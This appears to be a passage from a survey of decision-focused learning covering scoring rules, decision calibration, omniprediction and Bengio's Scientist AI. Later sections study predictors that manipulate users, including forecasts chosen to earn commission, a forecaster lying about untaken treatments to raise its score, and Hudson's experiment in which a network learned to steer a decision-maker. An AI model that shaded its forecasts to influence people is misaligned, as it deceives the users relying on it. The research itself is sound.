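Suppose protecting a boat costs 3, and a storm does 10 of damage to an unprotected one. The owner should protect the boat when the probability of a storm is at least 0.3. If the true probability is 0.4, forecasts of 0.31 and 0.99 both lead the owner to protect the boat, at a cost of 3. A forecast of 0.29 leads the owner to leave it unprotected, at an expected cost of 4.

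A scoring rule assigns a score to a forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if forecasters do best on average by reporting their true belief, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The decision loss is proper here because no forecast leads to a lower expected cost than the true one, but it isn't strictly proper because every forecast from 0.3 to 1 leads to the same expected cost.

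A strict incentive returns when the same forecast serves enough different decisions. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, explains this with a theorem that M. J. Schervish published in 1989. Let an owner's threshold $\theta$ be the cost of protection divided by the damage. If the damage is 1, an owner who protects the boat needlessly loses $\theta$ compared with hindsight, and an owner caught unprotected loses $1-\theta$. Let $m(\theta)$ be the weight of owners with threshold $\theta$, which grows with their number and with how much they have at stake. A forecast $f$ then has a total loss of

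$$\int_f^1 (1-\theta)\,m(\theta)\,d\theta \;\text{ if a storm comes,} \qquad \int_0^f \theta\, m(\theta)\,d\theta \;\text{ if not}$$

The first integral covers the owners whose thresholds were too high for them to act, and the second covers those who acted unnecessarily. By Schervish's theorem, this total is always a proper scoring rule, and it is strictly proper if $m$ is positive for almost every threshold.

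With equal weights, the integrals are $(1-f)^2/2$ and $f^2/2$, each half the squared error. For yes-or-no events, ordinary training on squared error is therefore already decision-focused training for a population whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. In the table, the damage stays at 10 and the true probability at 0.4.

| Forecast | Expected cost for the first owner | Average extra cost over all owners |
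|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 4 | 0.06 |
| 0.31 | 3 | 0.04 |
| 0.40 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 3 | 1.74 |

A forecast of 0.99 does not harm the first owner, but it misleads every owner with a threshold between 0.4 and 0.99. Small errors do the average owner very little harm, so the incentive to forecast the exact probability is strict but weak.

Other weights give other scoring rules. The logarithmic score puts most weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, which suits decisions such as whether to insure a house against fire, where a probability of 0.01 is very different from 0.0001. If the only thresholds are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the true probability is 0.4, any forecast between 0.3 and 0.6 is as good as the true one. In *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025) use the converse result that, apart from some technical exceptions, every bounded proper loss for a yes-or-no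 event is a weighted mix of these single-threshold losses, so choosing a measure of accuracy means choosing how much weight to give each decision.

### What the incentive depends on

A forecast serving many decision-makers has to give the full probability distribution. For a storm, that is one number, the probability that it occurs. But a single figure for newspaper demand leaves out the spread, which is why training on the seller's costs moved that figure from the average to a quantile.

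Users also have to respond optimally. Suppose an owner with the same costs protects the boat only when the forecast is at least 0.5. If the true probability is 0.4, an accurate forecast of 0.4 leaves the boat unprotected at an expected cost of 4, while an exaggerated forecast of 0.5 lowers the cost to 3. The decision loss is then no longer proper, and training on it rewards exaggeration. The portfolio optimizer with the wrong covariance matrix distorted forecasts in the same way.

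Levinstein also assumes that neither the forecast nor the action changes the chance of the event. This is a safe assumption for storms, but it can fail when people are able to make a forecast come true. Consequence-invariant training is motivated by this concern.

Even when all of this holds, a misspecified model can't give the true probability everywhere, and different users would prefer different errors.

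### Decision calibration

One response is to check that users can safely take the forecasts at face value. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, call a predictor $\hat p$ decision-calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\hat Y, \delta(\hat p(X)))\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Y, \delta(\hat p(X)))\big]$$

for every loss $\ell$ in a chosen family and every decision rule $\delta$ that is optimal for some loss in the family. On the left, the outcome $\hat Y$ is a random draw from the forecast, so this side is the loss a user would expect from reading the forecasts. On the right is the loss with real outcomes $Y$. When the two sides match, users know in advance what their decisions will cost on average. They also can't do better by responding to the forecasts as if they had some other loss in the family.

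This guarantee is weaker than ordinary calibration. Suppose the service forecasts 0.35 on 50 days and 0.45 on another 50, and storms come on 40% of the days in each group. Neither forecast is calibrated. But the boat owner with a threshold of 0.3 protects the boat on all 100 days, and the average forecast over those days is 0.4, which matches the storm rate. An owner with a threshold of 0.42 acts only on the days with a forecast of 0.45, and pays 4.2 on each to avoid an expected loss of 4. The guarantee therefore depends on which users the family includes.

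The weaker condition is useful when there are many possible outcomes. A forecast for seven skin diseases is a list of seven probabilities, and few patients share the same list, so there is little data for checking any one list. The number of possible lists grows exponentially with the number of diseases. Decision calibration requires checking only the average error across lists that lead to the same action. The amount of data needed grows polynomially in the number of outcomes and actions.

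Zhao and colleagues correct an existing model in steps. They search for the hypothetical user whose choices divide the forecasts into groups with the largest average errors, shift the forecasts in each group by that group's error, and repeat until no user's choices produce a group with a large average error. In a test on images of skin lesions, a hospital that trusted the original network would generally have had much larger losses than it expected. The main benefit of the correction was that expected and actual losses almost matched. The decisions improved only slightly, and the network's accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points.

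Checking the condition can still be difficult:

- *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally intractable in general, even for users with two actions. Zhao and colleagues get round this in practice with a smoothed search.
- Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*, study losses that are not linear in the outcome, such as a risk-averse investor's. Writing such losses in linear form can take a huge number $m$ of features of the outcome, and checking decision calibration then takes at least on the order of $\sqrt m$ observations. The dependence on $m$ disappears if users respond smoothly, choosing better actions more often but not always.
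- Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, ask how much users could gain by reinterpreting a forecast, for example by reading every 0.3 as 0.5. No finite sample is enough to estimate this for arbitrary reinterpretations. It becomes feasible if a higher forecast must never get a lower reading.

Decision calibration also does not measure how informative the forecasts are. If storms come on 20% of days, a service that forecasts 0.2 every day is perfectly decision-calibrated. The boat owner then never acts and loses 2 a day on average. If a simple rule based on air pressure had the owner protect the boat on 25% of days, including every day with a storm, the average cost would be 0.75 a day.

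### Omniprediction

A stronger requirement is that the forecast should do at least as well as such rules. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, define an omnipredictor as a single predictor that competes with a whole class of rules $H$ on every loss in a family. For each loss $\ell$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(k_\ell(p(x)), y)\big] \le \min_{h \in H}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(x), y)\big] + \varepsilon$$

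Here $k_\ell$ turns the forecast $p(x)$, without further data, into the action that would be best, or nearly best, if the forecast were true. The predictor $p$ must be the same for every loss, although the best rule $h$ can differ. A hospital could train one model of infection risk and use it to decide both who may go for a walk and who may work in a nursing home.

An ordinary model often can't do this. In one of their examples, the probability of an event is $x_1/(x_1+x_2)$ for two measurements $x_1$ and $x_2$. A user with a threshold of 0.5 should act when $x_1$ is greater than $x_2$, and one with a threshold of 0.8 should act when $x_1$ is more than four times $x_2$. These boundaries are lines from the origin with different slopes, whereas the boundaries of any one linear score are parallel. Recalibrating the score changes the probability assigned to each parallel line but not the lines'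 direction. Each user therefore needs a different linear model, and an omnipredictor for all of them has to be more complex than any of the rules it is compared with.

Gopalan and colleagues' method uses multicalibration, which requires forecasts to be calibrated within many overlapping groups as well as overall. More precisely, no rule in $H$ may be correlated with the outcome among cases with the same forecast. Any variation in a rule's action among those cases is then uncorrelated with the outcome, so for a convex loss the rule would do at least as well by taking its average action in all of them. No single action for those cases is better than the one the forecast recommends, so the rule can't beat the forecast.

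### What omniprediction costs

Early methods needed a lot of data. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025) reports that a 2023 method required on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ observations to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best rule, so halving $\varepsilon$ took about 1,000 times as much data. Training for one known loss needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ observations, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes about four times as much. The paper's algorithm matches this lower requirement, up to logarithmic factors, for a broad family of losses that includes all bounded proper losses.

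One version of the algorithm runs efficiently if it can call a routine that finds the best-fitting rule on a given dataset. That routine may be slow, for the same reason that minimising the SPO loss can be slow. The resulting predictor also chooses at random among many forecasts.

Gibbs and Tibshirani show why the earlier approach was slow. Checking calibration requires many cases with the same forecast, which limits the predictor to a few distinct values, but capturing how the outcome varies with the features requires many values. As a result, with $n$ observations, the error of methods that rely on calibration can't shrink faster than $n^{-2/5}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for omniprediction itself.

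Their alternative gives a fixed forecast for each case and works for proper losses. It trains a separate model for each of many thresholds, then merges them. Suppose the model for a threshold of 0.3 puts the storm risk below 0.3, while the model for 0.6 puts it above 0.6. The method looks up how often storms came on past days with the same contradiction. If storms came on 40% of those days, it overrules both models and forecasts a value between 0.3 and 0.6. In *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, Noarov and Roth (2026) have since removed the randomness for general losses at the same rate. They object to random forecasts partly because two identical people can get different predictions.

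These rates are possible only because the predictor has to match just a limited class of rules. If it had to match every rule, it would have to learn the true probabilities. With ten features and only a mild smoothness assumption, halving the error in those probabilities can take about 4,000 times as much data. If all the rules in $H$ are poor, an omnipredictor can therefore serve every user as well as the best rule in $H$ and still be far from the true probabilities.

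### A forecaster with its own aims

Forecasters may also care what users do. A utility might forecast strain on the power grid partly to get people to save electricity. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) studies a forecaster who chooses, from all the decision-calibrated predictors in a class, the one that best serves the forecaster's own aims.

Suppose the storm forecaster earns a commission whenever the boat owner pays for protection. Out of 100 days, 20 are dark, with a 0.6 probability of a storm, and 80 are clear, with a 0.1 probability. The forecaster can tell dark days from clear ones, but the owner can't.

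| Days | True probability | Honest forecast | Persuasive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dark | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 30 clear, picked at random | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 50 clear | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Days the owner buys protection** | | 20 | 50 |
| **Owner's expected total cost** | | 140 | 200 |

The persuasive forecasts are also calibrated in the ordinary sense, because storms come on 15 of the 50 days with a forecast of 0.3 and on 5 of the 50 with a forecast of 0.1. The owner can't gain by ignoring the warnings, since protection costs exactly as much as the expected damage on those days. The forecaster's commissions more than double, but the forecasts save the owner nothing, because never protecting the boat would also cost 200.

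Economists call this kind of influence Bayesian persuasion. The standard theory assumes that both sides know the probability of every possible situation, which is unrealistic when a forecast draws on hundreds of measurements. Tang and colleagues replace that assumption with decision calibration, which guarantees that receivers have no swap regret. This means they couldn't do better by consistently replacing one action with another, for example by staying unprotected whenever the forecast favours protection.

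Their algorithm is a game between two players. One looks for the predictor that serves the sender best, while the other raises the penalty on whichever calibration condition the predictor violates most. They prove that on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ observations are enough for the sender to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible result, and that the number of receivers adds only a logarithmic factor. With one receiver, the sender does almost as well as a sender who knows all the probabilities and chooses from the same class of predictors.

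Allowing small calibration errors gives the sender more room to influence the receiver's decision. In one of their examples, the true probability is always 0.5, which is also the receiver's threshold. Forecasts just below and just above 0.5 are both almost decision-calibrated, but the receiver acts differently on them, so the sender gets its full payoff in one case and nothing in the other.

Decision calibration therefore doesn't guarantee that a forecaster passes on what it knows or acts in the user's interests. Zhao and colleagues also warn that decision calibration lets a hospital rely on the average loss over its patients, but not promise any one patient a low expected loss. Omniprediction would rule out the persuasive forecasts in the table if the class of rules included "protect the boat on dark days", because that rule costs the owner only 140. But someone has to think of including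 that rule and have records of which days were dark.

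## Whether a decision-trained predictor is a policy, and whether it stays honest

The storm forecaster paid on commission chose forecasts for their effect on the boat owner, and the forecasts were still calibrated. Decision-focused training also selects forecasts for their effect on a decision, but to help the person deciding.

Sadana and colleagues point out that a forecaster joined to an optimizer is always a policy, even in a two-stage pipeline. In the two-road example, a model that forecasts 1.2 for the uncertain road and a model that forecasts 5.0 both send the driver down the fixed road, so they are the same policy on that day. They differ in whether training selected their parameters to predict the road's actual travel time closely or only to choose the right road. The driver's choice doesn't reveal which training a model had, and anyone who wants to know the travel time needs that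 information.

### Three meanings of honesty

An honest forecast can mean one that is accurate, one that is calibrated, or one that nobody chose for its effects. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, use the word mainly in the last sense. They call a predictor honest if its data, model class and prior assumptions determine its answers, regardless of the consequences of giving them, so an honest predictor can still be wrong.

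These properties can come apart in almost any combination:

| Forecast | Accurate | Calibrated | Not chosen for its effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of a storm every day, where storms come on 20% of days | no | yes | yes |
| Rainfall from a model with a faulty sensor | no | no | yes |
| Storm warnings issued to earn commission | no | yes | no |
| "Prices will rise", issued because it makes people buy | yes | yes | no |
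| 5.0 for a road that costs 1.2, from decision-focused training | no | no | no |

The price forecast comes from *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a post by Rubi and Johannes about AI systems that only answer questions. If a highly trusted system predicts that share prices will rise, people buy and prices rise, and if it predicts a fall, people sell and prices fall. Either forecast would be accurate, so accuracy alone can't determine which one the system gives.

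*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) defines honesty as reporting one's actual beliefs. That definition fits a human expert better than a decision-trained network, because a network that outputs 5.0 for a road's cost may contain no other estimate of that cost, and so no belief that differs from its output.

### Learning from the costs of its own decisions

Most decision-focused methods need to know how every option would have turned out. A delivery company with partial feedback knows only how long its vans took on the routes they drove. *Decision-Focused On-Policy Learning for Contextual Linear Optimization with Partial Feedback* (Benslimane, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns from this feedback while the vans are running.

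The model draws its forecast at random from a distribution, and the optimizer chooses the best route for that forecast. As in the perturbation methods, the randomness provides a usable gradient, but here it also makes the vans try different routes.

A policy gradient, the standard tool of reinforcement learning, then adjusts the distribution using only the cost of the route taken. Suppose the forecast for the uncertain road is normal with mean $m = 0.9$ and standard deviation $\sigma = 0.2$. The fixed road costs 1.0 and the uncertain road costs 1.2. If the draw is $\hat c$ and the trip costs $y$, the estimated slope of the average cost with respect to $m$ is

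$$y\,\frac{\hat c - m}{\sigma^2}$$

A draw of 1.1 leads to the fixed road and gives an estimate of $1.0 \times 5 = 5$. A draw of 0.7 leads to the uncertain road and gives an estimate of $1.2 \times (-5) = -6$. The two estimates average −0.5, so raising $m$ should lower the cost. The exact slope is −0.35, so a single estimate can be more than ten times too large in magnitude. Subtracting a typical cost of 1.1 from $y$ doesn't change the long-run average, but it makes both of these estimates −0.5.

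The formula never compares the forecast with a road's actual travel time. If the uncertain road always takes 1.2, the average update raises $m$ forever, though more and more slowly.

Benslimane and colleagues therefore train a second model, $f$, to estimate the true average cost of each road. If $w$ is the route taken, its loss is

$$\big(y - w^\top f(x)\big)^2$$

The true average costs minimise this loss whichever policy chooses the routes that supply the data. In this setting, the choice of route depends only on the context and the random draw, so it adds no information about that day's traffic beyond what the context gives. The method then trains the first model on the estimated costs as if they had been observed, using SPO+ or a similar loss. Hu and colleagues had already used such estimates offline, with data from an old policy. The final update is a weighted average of the signal from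 the estimated costs and the policy gradient, and in the experiments the weight on the policy gradient shrinks over time.

Benslimane and colleagues prove that the average squared slope of the cost shrinks as $T^{-1/2}$ over $T$ rounds. Training therefore approaches a point where small changes no longer help, though that point may not be the best policy. The proof assumes that the second model can represent the true average costs and that the vans vary their routes enough to identify those costs.

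The second requirement is hard to meet. Every route through a junction in the middle of the 5×5 grid uses one road in and one road out, so if both roads in became a minute faster and both roads out a minute slower, no route's total time would change. Even after driving all 70 routes, a company that records only total times couldn't tell the original road times from the altered ones. This doesn't affect the choice among those routes, but it would matter to anyone who wanted the time for a single road.

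The table shows the total decision loss in four tests where the only feedback was the total cost of each decision. The baseline, whose loss is set to 100, fits a cost model to the same feedback and always picks the decision with the lowest predicted cost. Linear Thompson sampling, a standard method, also fits a cost model for accuracy, but draws the model's parameters at random to encourage exploration.

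| Method | Item selection | Grid routes | Pricing | Electricity scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Policy gradient only | 58 | 91 | 116 | 249 |
| Estimated costs only | 29 | 80 | 95 | 54 |
| Both | 24 | 76 | 95 | 60 |
| Linear Thompson sampling | 26 | 73 | 99 | 86 |

Most of the gain comes from the estimated costs. The policy gradient alone did worse than the baseline on two of the four problems, and adding it to the estimated costs gave a clear improvement only on item selection and routes. Linear Thompson sampling did slightly better than the combined method on routes, so a model trained for accuracy can still do about as well if it explores well. When the learner also received the cost of each part of its decision, such as each road on the route, the combined method's loss fell by 26% to 58%.

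Benslimane and colleagues describe the first model in this system as a policy, and its sampled costs are used to choose routes. The second is an ordinary forecast, so a planner who needs travel times should use that one. This separation holds only if the vans are too few to affect traffic. If they caused congestion, the policy gradient would reward the first model's forecasts for traffic conditions those forecasts had caused, and the travel times the second model learns to predict would change with the policy.

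### A predictor with no stake in its effects

Yoshua Bengio's 1997 stock-forecasting network learned from the trading profits its forecasts led to. His 2026 paper with Richardson and others proposes ruling out selection by such outcomes for a system called Scientist AI. The reason, according to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, is that training models to please people trains them to "care" about the consequences of their outputs, which can lead to goals that nobody intended.

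The system's core, the Predictor, assigns probabilities to statements in ordinary language. It starts with initial probabilities (the prior), and training moves them towards what they would be after accounting for a fixed dataset (the posterior). The dataset records most sources as claims that someone made, not as facts. For example, it records "The Earth is flat" as "this website stated that the Earth is flat", and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true.

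Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that no part of it may reward, rank or select a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of deploying its answers. This includes choosing between checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. For example, developers may not release two checkpoints and keep whichever leads to better results, but they may record what happened and add it to the data for a later training run.

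The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. For example, someone could ask how likely a bank run would be if the system published a gloomy forecast. But training must not favour a version of the Predictor because its forecasts prevent bank runs. A guardrail outside the Predictor can withhold an answer if the predicted increase in the risk of harm is too great.

A random walk illustrates the more formal version of the rule. A counter starts at 0 and moves one step right or left each second. The probability of a step to the right equals the predictor's published forecast, as long as that is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in this range is therefore perfectly calibrated, and a predictor could steer the counter to 5 by forecasting a 75% chance of a step right whenever the counter is below 5 and a 75% chance of a step left whenever it is above.

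Bengio and colleagues rule this out by symmetry. Before the walk begins, every possible future is as likely as its mirror image. A consequence-invariant predictor has to treat the two alike, so if it forecasts 75% right at −3, it must forecast 75% left at 3. Steering to 5 requires 75% right at both positions, which breaks the symmetry. Steering to 0 preserves the symmetry, so the condition doesn't rule it out. They apply the condition to the training process, not to every predictor it produces along the way, because a half-trained predictor will make lopsided errors by accident.

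Their main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

If randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training objective, $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the highest proportion of dangerous predictors in any group. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that proportion. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ were one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

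The proof is short, so the argument depends on whether both numbers are small, and no one can calculate either directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot guardrail would have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users. If each misjudgment had a probability of 1% and all were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence. This matters because one fault in a network can produce thousands of errors in the same direction, as may have happened in the portfolio experiment, where the errors for individual stocks kept the same sign for years. They argue that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards the dangerous predictors.

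### Objections to the design

Rubi and Johannes point out that historical data contain no cases in which the predictor's own answer changed the outcome. A predictor that ignores its influence and one that exploits it would therefore fit the data equally well, so training on such data can't determine which one results. They think a predictor that ignores all its influence is unlikely to arise by default. They see some reason to expect one that simply reports its estimates, since that takes less calculation than working out which report would score best. Such a predictor would at least not prefer one self-fulfilling forecast over another. One commenter thought it obvious that a predictor would by default consider each question in isolation. The reply was that this is more likely than not, but that training doesn't favor it and there is no way to guarantee it.

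Bengio and colleagues respond by making the influence explicit. They train their Predictor to answer questions of the form "what happens if the system publishes this answer?", and they block any training signal from flowing back through the published answer. If several answers would come true once published, code outside the Predictor chooses among them. Someone still has to decide whether prices should rise or fall, but the choice now follows criteria that people can audit instead of being hidden inside a network.

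Scientist AI's proponents concede that the network could contain knowledge that never appears in its stated reasoning. Their safety argument also doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse, or agents that other people build around the Predictor. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an outside critique, argues that the proposal doesn't adequately address what would follow from success and would run into the same alignment failures as AI agents. The plan also lacks an algorithm for sorting raw text into claims and facts, and so far only lists requirements for that step.

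### Where training on past records falls

Ordinary decision-focused learning uses a fixed dataset, as Scientist AI does. But its loss ranks predictors by how well the decisions they lead to would have turned out, which is a predicted consequence of deploying them. Decision-focused learning therefore breaks the rule as Bengio and colleagues state it in words.

Many two-stage pipelines also select a predictor for its effects. Mandi and colleagues, for example, tuned even their accuracy-trained pipeline for the lowest decision loss. Choosing a learning rate this way selects for effects much more weakly than training every parameter on them does.

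Offline decision-focused learning seems to pass the formal version of the rule, however, which rearranges possible futures and leaves the past alone. The decision loss depends only on forecasts for days already on record, so no such rearrangement changes it. Bengio and colleagues say that the exact relationship between their two versions still needs work. The decision loss does fail another of their requirements, that the honest posterior should be the only forecast that minimises the training objective. For example, forecasts of 1.2 and 5.0 for the uncertain road give the same decision loss.

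It is less clear whether this amounts to implicit agency, which Bengio and colleagues define as "goal-directed behavior that designers never specified". The main argument against it is that the forecast doesn't affect the recorded costs. A model can lower its loss only by choosing better among options whose costs are already fixed, so training can't reward it for changing the world. The loss also scores each day separately, so a forecast gets no credit for making the next day's problem easier. And the designers did specify the goal, which was to cut costs.

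They didn't specify the means, however, and that is the better argument for the other side. The boat owner in the earlier example waits for too high a storm probability before acting, so decision-focused training favours an exaggerated forecast. A human adviser who exaggerated for the same reason would be manipulating the owner, even if the adviser meant well. Training can produce the exaggeration without anyone programming it, and an owner who sees only the forecast can't detect it on the day.

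An offline decision-trained predictor can therefore fairly be called an "implicit policy", but "agent" suggests more than its training can account for. Its parameters encode a way of acting under one set of costs and rules, so a new objective requires retraining. SAHELI is a little closer to being an agent, because its training objective was an estimate of how calls would change women's behaviour, though that estimate also came from past records.

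The case for calling it agency becomes stronger once results from deployment affect which model survives. Hudson lists four ways in which a predictor could come to exploit its influence without anyone deliberately training it to:

- The model searches for the forecast with the best expected score.
- Something other than gradient descent selects among models, such as competition between firms.
- A model trained only on historical data carries its habits into a setting where it can affect outcomes.
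- Developers build powerful models by some process that doesn't use gradients.

A retailer can make forecasters compete without any exotic technology by trying several each year and renewing the contract of whichever one earns it the most. It then selects for every effect the demand forecasts have on its earnings, including those that come through changes in how its customers and suppliers behave.

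### Forecasts about actions nobody takes

When actions change outcomes, a planner needs a forecast for each possible action but can check only the forecast for the action it chooses. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of recovery with treatment A and 25% with treatment B, and the doctor always picks the treatment with the higher forecast chance of recovery. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome.

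| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Treatment given | Forecaster's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | A | −0.69 |
| 20% | 25% | B | −0.56 |

Lying about A earns the forecaster a higher score, because failure under B is easier to predict than a coin toss under A. The lie isn't penalized, since nobody receives A and its forecast goes unscored. The numbers come from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm, which Hudson builds on. The paper proved that if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can remove this incentive to lie for a single forecaster.

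Rewarding accuracy creates the incentive to mislead here. A forecaster rewarded for the patient's recovery would benefit if the doctor chose A, so decision-focused training removes this conflict. But someone has to specify how much each outcome is worth, and the forecasts can no longer be read as probabilities, because forecasts of 99% and 0% would lead to A just as well as 50% and 25%.

Randomising the choice of action also restores honest forecasts, as long as every action has some chance of being taken. This randomness serves the same purpose as the varied routes that Benslimane and colleagues need. But a doctor can't give patients a treatment known to be dangerous to keep a forecaster honest.

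Hudson's solution is to score at least two forecasters against each other. With two, each receives its own accuracy score minus the other's. Steering the doctor towards a predictable treatment raises both accuracy scores equally, so neither forecaster gains. For each treatment, the doctor uses the more favourable of the two forecasts. If one forecaster falsely gives A 20% while the other correctly gives it 50%, the patient still gets A and the false forecaster's average score is −0.22. Hudson proves that the doctor then always chooses the best action, and that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. Under this scheme, honesty about the rejected treatment neither raises nor lowers a forecaster's score.

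### Bias and strategy

Experiments in this literature have found bias in decision-trained predictors, but not strategic behaviour. The biases include inflated predictions of stock returns and predicted advertising totals far above the true ones. Losses that are flat over wide ranges, noisy data and restricted models can explain these errors without any tendency to influence people. To show strategic behaviour, an experimenter would have to change only the forecast's influence, keeping the facts the same, and find that the forecast changed in a way that exploited that influence. Researchers have mostly measured costs and forecast errors, so the lack of such findings is weak evidence that the behaviour can't occur.

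In the closest experiment, Hudson trained a predictor for accuracy in a simulated world with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. A simulated decision-maker favoured the actions whose forecasts looked best. Hudson deliberately ran the training gradient through that choice, so the predictor could improve its score by changing which action the decision-maker took.

It did. Its accuracy on the chosen actions rose further than under any other training method, but its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. Networks trained with the zero-sum score kept improving on both measures of accuracy and led to better decisions. In a second test, zero-sum training between two slightly different copies of a network removed steering the network had already learned, and did so faster than cutting the gradient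 through the decision-maker's choice.

The experiment shows that a network can learn to steer a decision when training rewards it for doing so. It doesn't show that steering emerges from ordinary decision-focused training on recorded costs, where the gradient also passes through a decision but the costs stay fixed.

### Models trained for value

Reinforcement learning offers more evidence on how far one can trust a model trained for a purpose other than describing the world. MuZero, which plays chess, Go and Atari games, plans with a model it has learned. That model is trained to predict only what planning uses, such as rewards and the value of a position (the total reward expected from there on), so it doesn't have to reproduce the board or the screen.

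Researchers call a model value-equivalent if it gives the right values for a chosen set of policies, even if it gets other things wrong. Grimm and colleagues show in *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) that minimising a variant of MuZero's loss also minimises a measure of value equivalence for the policy that collected the data. This guarantee doesn't extend to other policies. For example, if a commute has two legs that take 20 and 10 minutes, and a model puts them at 10 and 20, it gets the 30-minute total right but is 10 minutes out for any new trip that uses only one of the legs.

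*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found this kind of failure in practice. The learned model generally couldn't evaluate policies accurately, and its evaluations got worse the more a policy differed from the one that had collected the data. Planning from scratch with the model therefore didn't work well. MuZero avoids much of this problem because its search favours moves that its existing policy makes likely, which keeps it in situations where the model is more accurate. The parallel with decision-focused learning is close but not exact, because MuZero's value predictions have to match observed results, whereas a decision-trained forecast only has to lead to the right action.

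Some value-trained models are systematically too optimistic, as well as unreliable outside the setting they were trained for. *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs* (Zhao, Karunakaram and colleagues, 2026) studies problems where a planner acts repeatedly and the model predicts how each action changes the situation. A simple objective adds up the true rewards in the future that the model predicts. Suppose a repair gives a machine a 50% chance of working next week, and a working week earns 100. If the model predicts 90%, the objective counts an expected reward of 90 instead of 50, so training favours the false prediction.

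Their correction penalises the model for outcomes that the true probabilities don't allow. Here it subtracts 40 for the extra 40 percentage points, which brings the credit back to 50, and a further penalty on the mismatch makes the false prediction score worse than the true one. Zhao and colleagues prove that the true probabilities then minimise the loss, though other predictions that lead to an optimal plan may tie with them. They also smooth the training by averaging over randomly simplified versions of the problem, but the proof doesn't automatically cover this variant of the method.

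*DT²* (Amad and van der Schaar, 2026) suggests that training for decisions can still produce a model that works for new policies. Its models are digital twins, which simulate a real system such as a patient's blood sugar. A doctor might use one to compare plans for high, low and adaptive insulin doses. Even the most accurate twin can rank these plans wrongly if small errors move the predicted blood sugar into or out of the healthy range.

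Amad and van der Schaar first estimate from past data how well each candidate policy would do. They then train the twin on a weighted sum of two losses, one for simulation error and one for ranking the policies differently from those estimates. On simulated control tasks, this cut the loss from choosing the wrong policy by more than half and raised the squared error by only 17%. The improvement in ranking also held for policies not used in training.

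The simulation loss probably explains much of the difference from MuZero, because it trains the twin to match what actually happened, even in details that don't affect the ranking. The twin's error rose only slightly, whereas the errors of the power-scheduling forecasts trained only on decisions grew at least twentyfold. But the rankings used in training are estimates from past data. If the data include few patients on adaptive doses, the twin may learn a mistaken ranking and produce believable simulations that agree with it.
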